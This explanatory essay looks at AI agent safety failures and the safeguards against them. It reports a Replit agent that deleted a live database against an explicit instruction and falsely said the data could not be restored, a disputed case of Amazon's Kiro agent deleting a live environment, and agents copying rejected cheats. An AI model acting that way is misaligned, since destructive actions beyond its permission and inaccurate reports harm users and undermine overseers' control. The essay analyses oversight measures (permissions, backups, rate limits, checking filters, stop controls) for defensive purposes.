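In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent made by Replit, a programming platform. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and recovered it.

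Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable". The agent could write to that database because Replit had not separated it from the development database. The human check was Lemkin's instruction, which the software did not enforce. Masad said Replit was starting to separate the two databases automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

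The second case is disputed. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their spending, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to its unnamed sources, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem, and Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

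Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than Amazon intended, and the change went through without a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

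Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But few engineers would delete a live environment to repair it, so the agent made an existing weakness more dangerous. Amazon's remedy suggests that the company didn't consider one person's approval sufficient for such a change.

### Which older safeguards carry over

*Narrow permissions* are the fail-safe that carries over best to AI agents. Lemkin's instruction and the rule in Vaid's experiments were both clear, and agents broke both. A permission works like an interlock, because an agent without the password to a database can't delete it, whatever its context contains. But it is hard to decide in advance what access an agent will need. If it has to ask for access 20 times a day, somebody will eventually give it access to everything, much as factory workers bypass a guard that gets in their way.

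*Working on copies instead of live data* would have protected Lemkin's records. It suits programming well because a person can inspect the changes before they reach the live system. But a fault that appears only under real load, like the one in Microsoft's gateway servers, won't show up in a copy. Copies are also little use to an agent repairing an outage in the live system.

*Reversible actions* saved Lemkin's data, but he nearly didn't try to restore it because the agent had told him he couldn't. The operator needs to test the restore function before an accident and store backups where the agent has no permission to delete them. The operator can usually rebuild a deleted environment, but if that takes 13 hours, customers have an outage for that long.

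*Spending and rate limits* have to be based on a measure of harm, as with the Therac-25. A limit of ten commands a minute would not have helped Lemkin, since one command can empty a database. A limit of 100 deleted records an hour is more useful, because if someone reads the log every four hours, the agent can delete at most 400 records before anyone notices. A team of agents also needs a limit on its combined total, since 200 agents that may each spend £50 can spend £10,000 between them.

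*Independent checking* is harder to transfer. A second copy of the same model may share the first one's blind spots, and even a good reviewer isn't enough if its verdict has no effect. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits messages into single claims, checks them, and sends false ones back for correction. When they planted a falsehood and used no filter, about 2 per cent of runs ended with a clean result. When the filter could detect false claims but not block them, the figure was 3 per cent, although the runs used nearly five times as much computing. When the filter could also block false claims, the figure rose to between 89 and 94 per cent on average, depending on how much the filter verified.

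Together with the rejected cheats in Vaid's experiments, this suggests that an operator should remove rejected work from everything that other agents can read, and keep a copy elsewhere for investigators. Human organisations rarely need this rule because people, unlike many agents, seldom copy a colleague's report once they see it marked "rejected".

A *stop control* has to work from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its passwords, and it has to reach every copy of the agent. Stopping one agent in a team leaves its errors in the shared record. It can also leave a job half done, for example with only some of a database's records moved, which may be worse than finishing the job or never starting it. The operator therefore has to know the safe state for each kind of task, and the only way to find out is to stop agents partway through on a copy of the system. None of the experiments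 above tested this.

### Should agents be first to repair an outage?

Software companies keep engineers on call to deal with failures at any hour. Boris Tane, a software engineer, argues that agents can now do most of this work. He wants them to investigate every alert, fix what they can and wake a person only when they find something new. He founded a company based on this idea, so he has a stake in it, but the case for it is strong. Many alerts have routine causes, and an agent can start reading logs within seconds, while an engineer may have to wake up first.

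Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, agrees in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will often succeed, but worries about what happens when they don't. Tane assumes that an agent that can't solve a problem will call a person, but Hochstein thinks it may keep trying and make things worse. The engineers would then arrive late, face both the original fault and the effects of the attempted repairs, and might have to counteract agents that are still making changes. As evidence that agents behave unexpectedly, he cites a talk by OpenAI about agents that caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

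Hochstein offers a prediction rather than an actual case, but the earlier accidents in automated systems support it. AWS's automation could not repair the empty DNS record it had created, and MCAS kept undoing the pilots' corrections.

Average repair times can't settle the dispute. Suppose engineers take 40 minutes to fix a typical outage, while an agent fixes 90 per cent of outages in 5 minutes and makes the other 10 per cent worse. The average repair time still falls as long as those bad cases last less than about six hours. A company that tracks only the average would count this as a success even if its worst outages became several times longer.

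The engineers would also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. If agents handle nine outages in ten, the engineers see only the hardest tenth, after the agents have altered the evidence.

A more cautious arrangement keeps most of the speed. The agent investigates every alert at once and reports what it finds, but it may take only a few listed, reversible actions, such as restarting a single server or undoing the latest change. It gets one attempt, like the redesigned MCAS, and if the fault is still there after a few minutes, it calls an engineer. As soon as the engineer takes over, the agent has read-only access. An agent under these rules will sometimes wake people for problems it could have solved on a second try.
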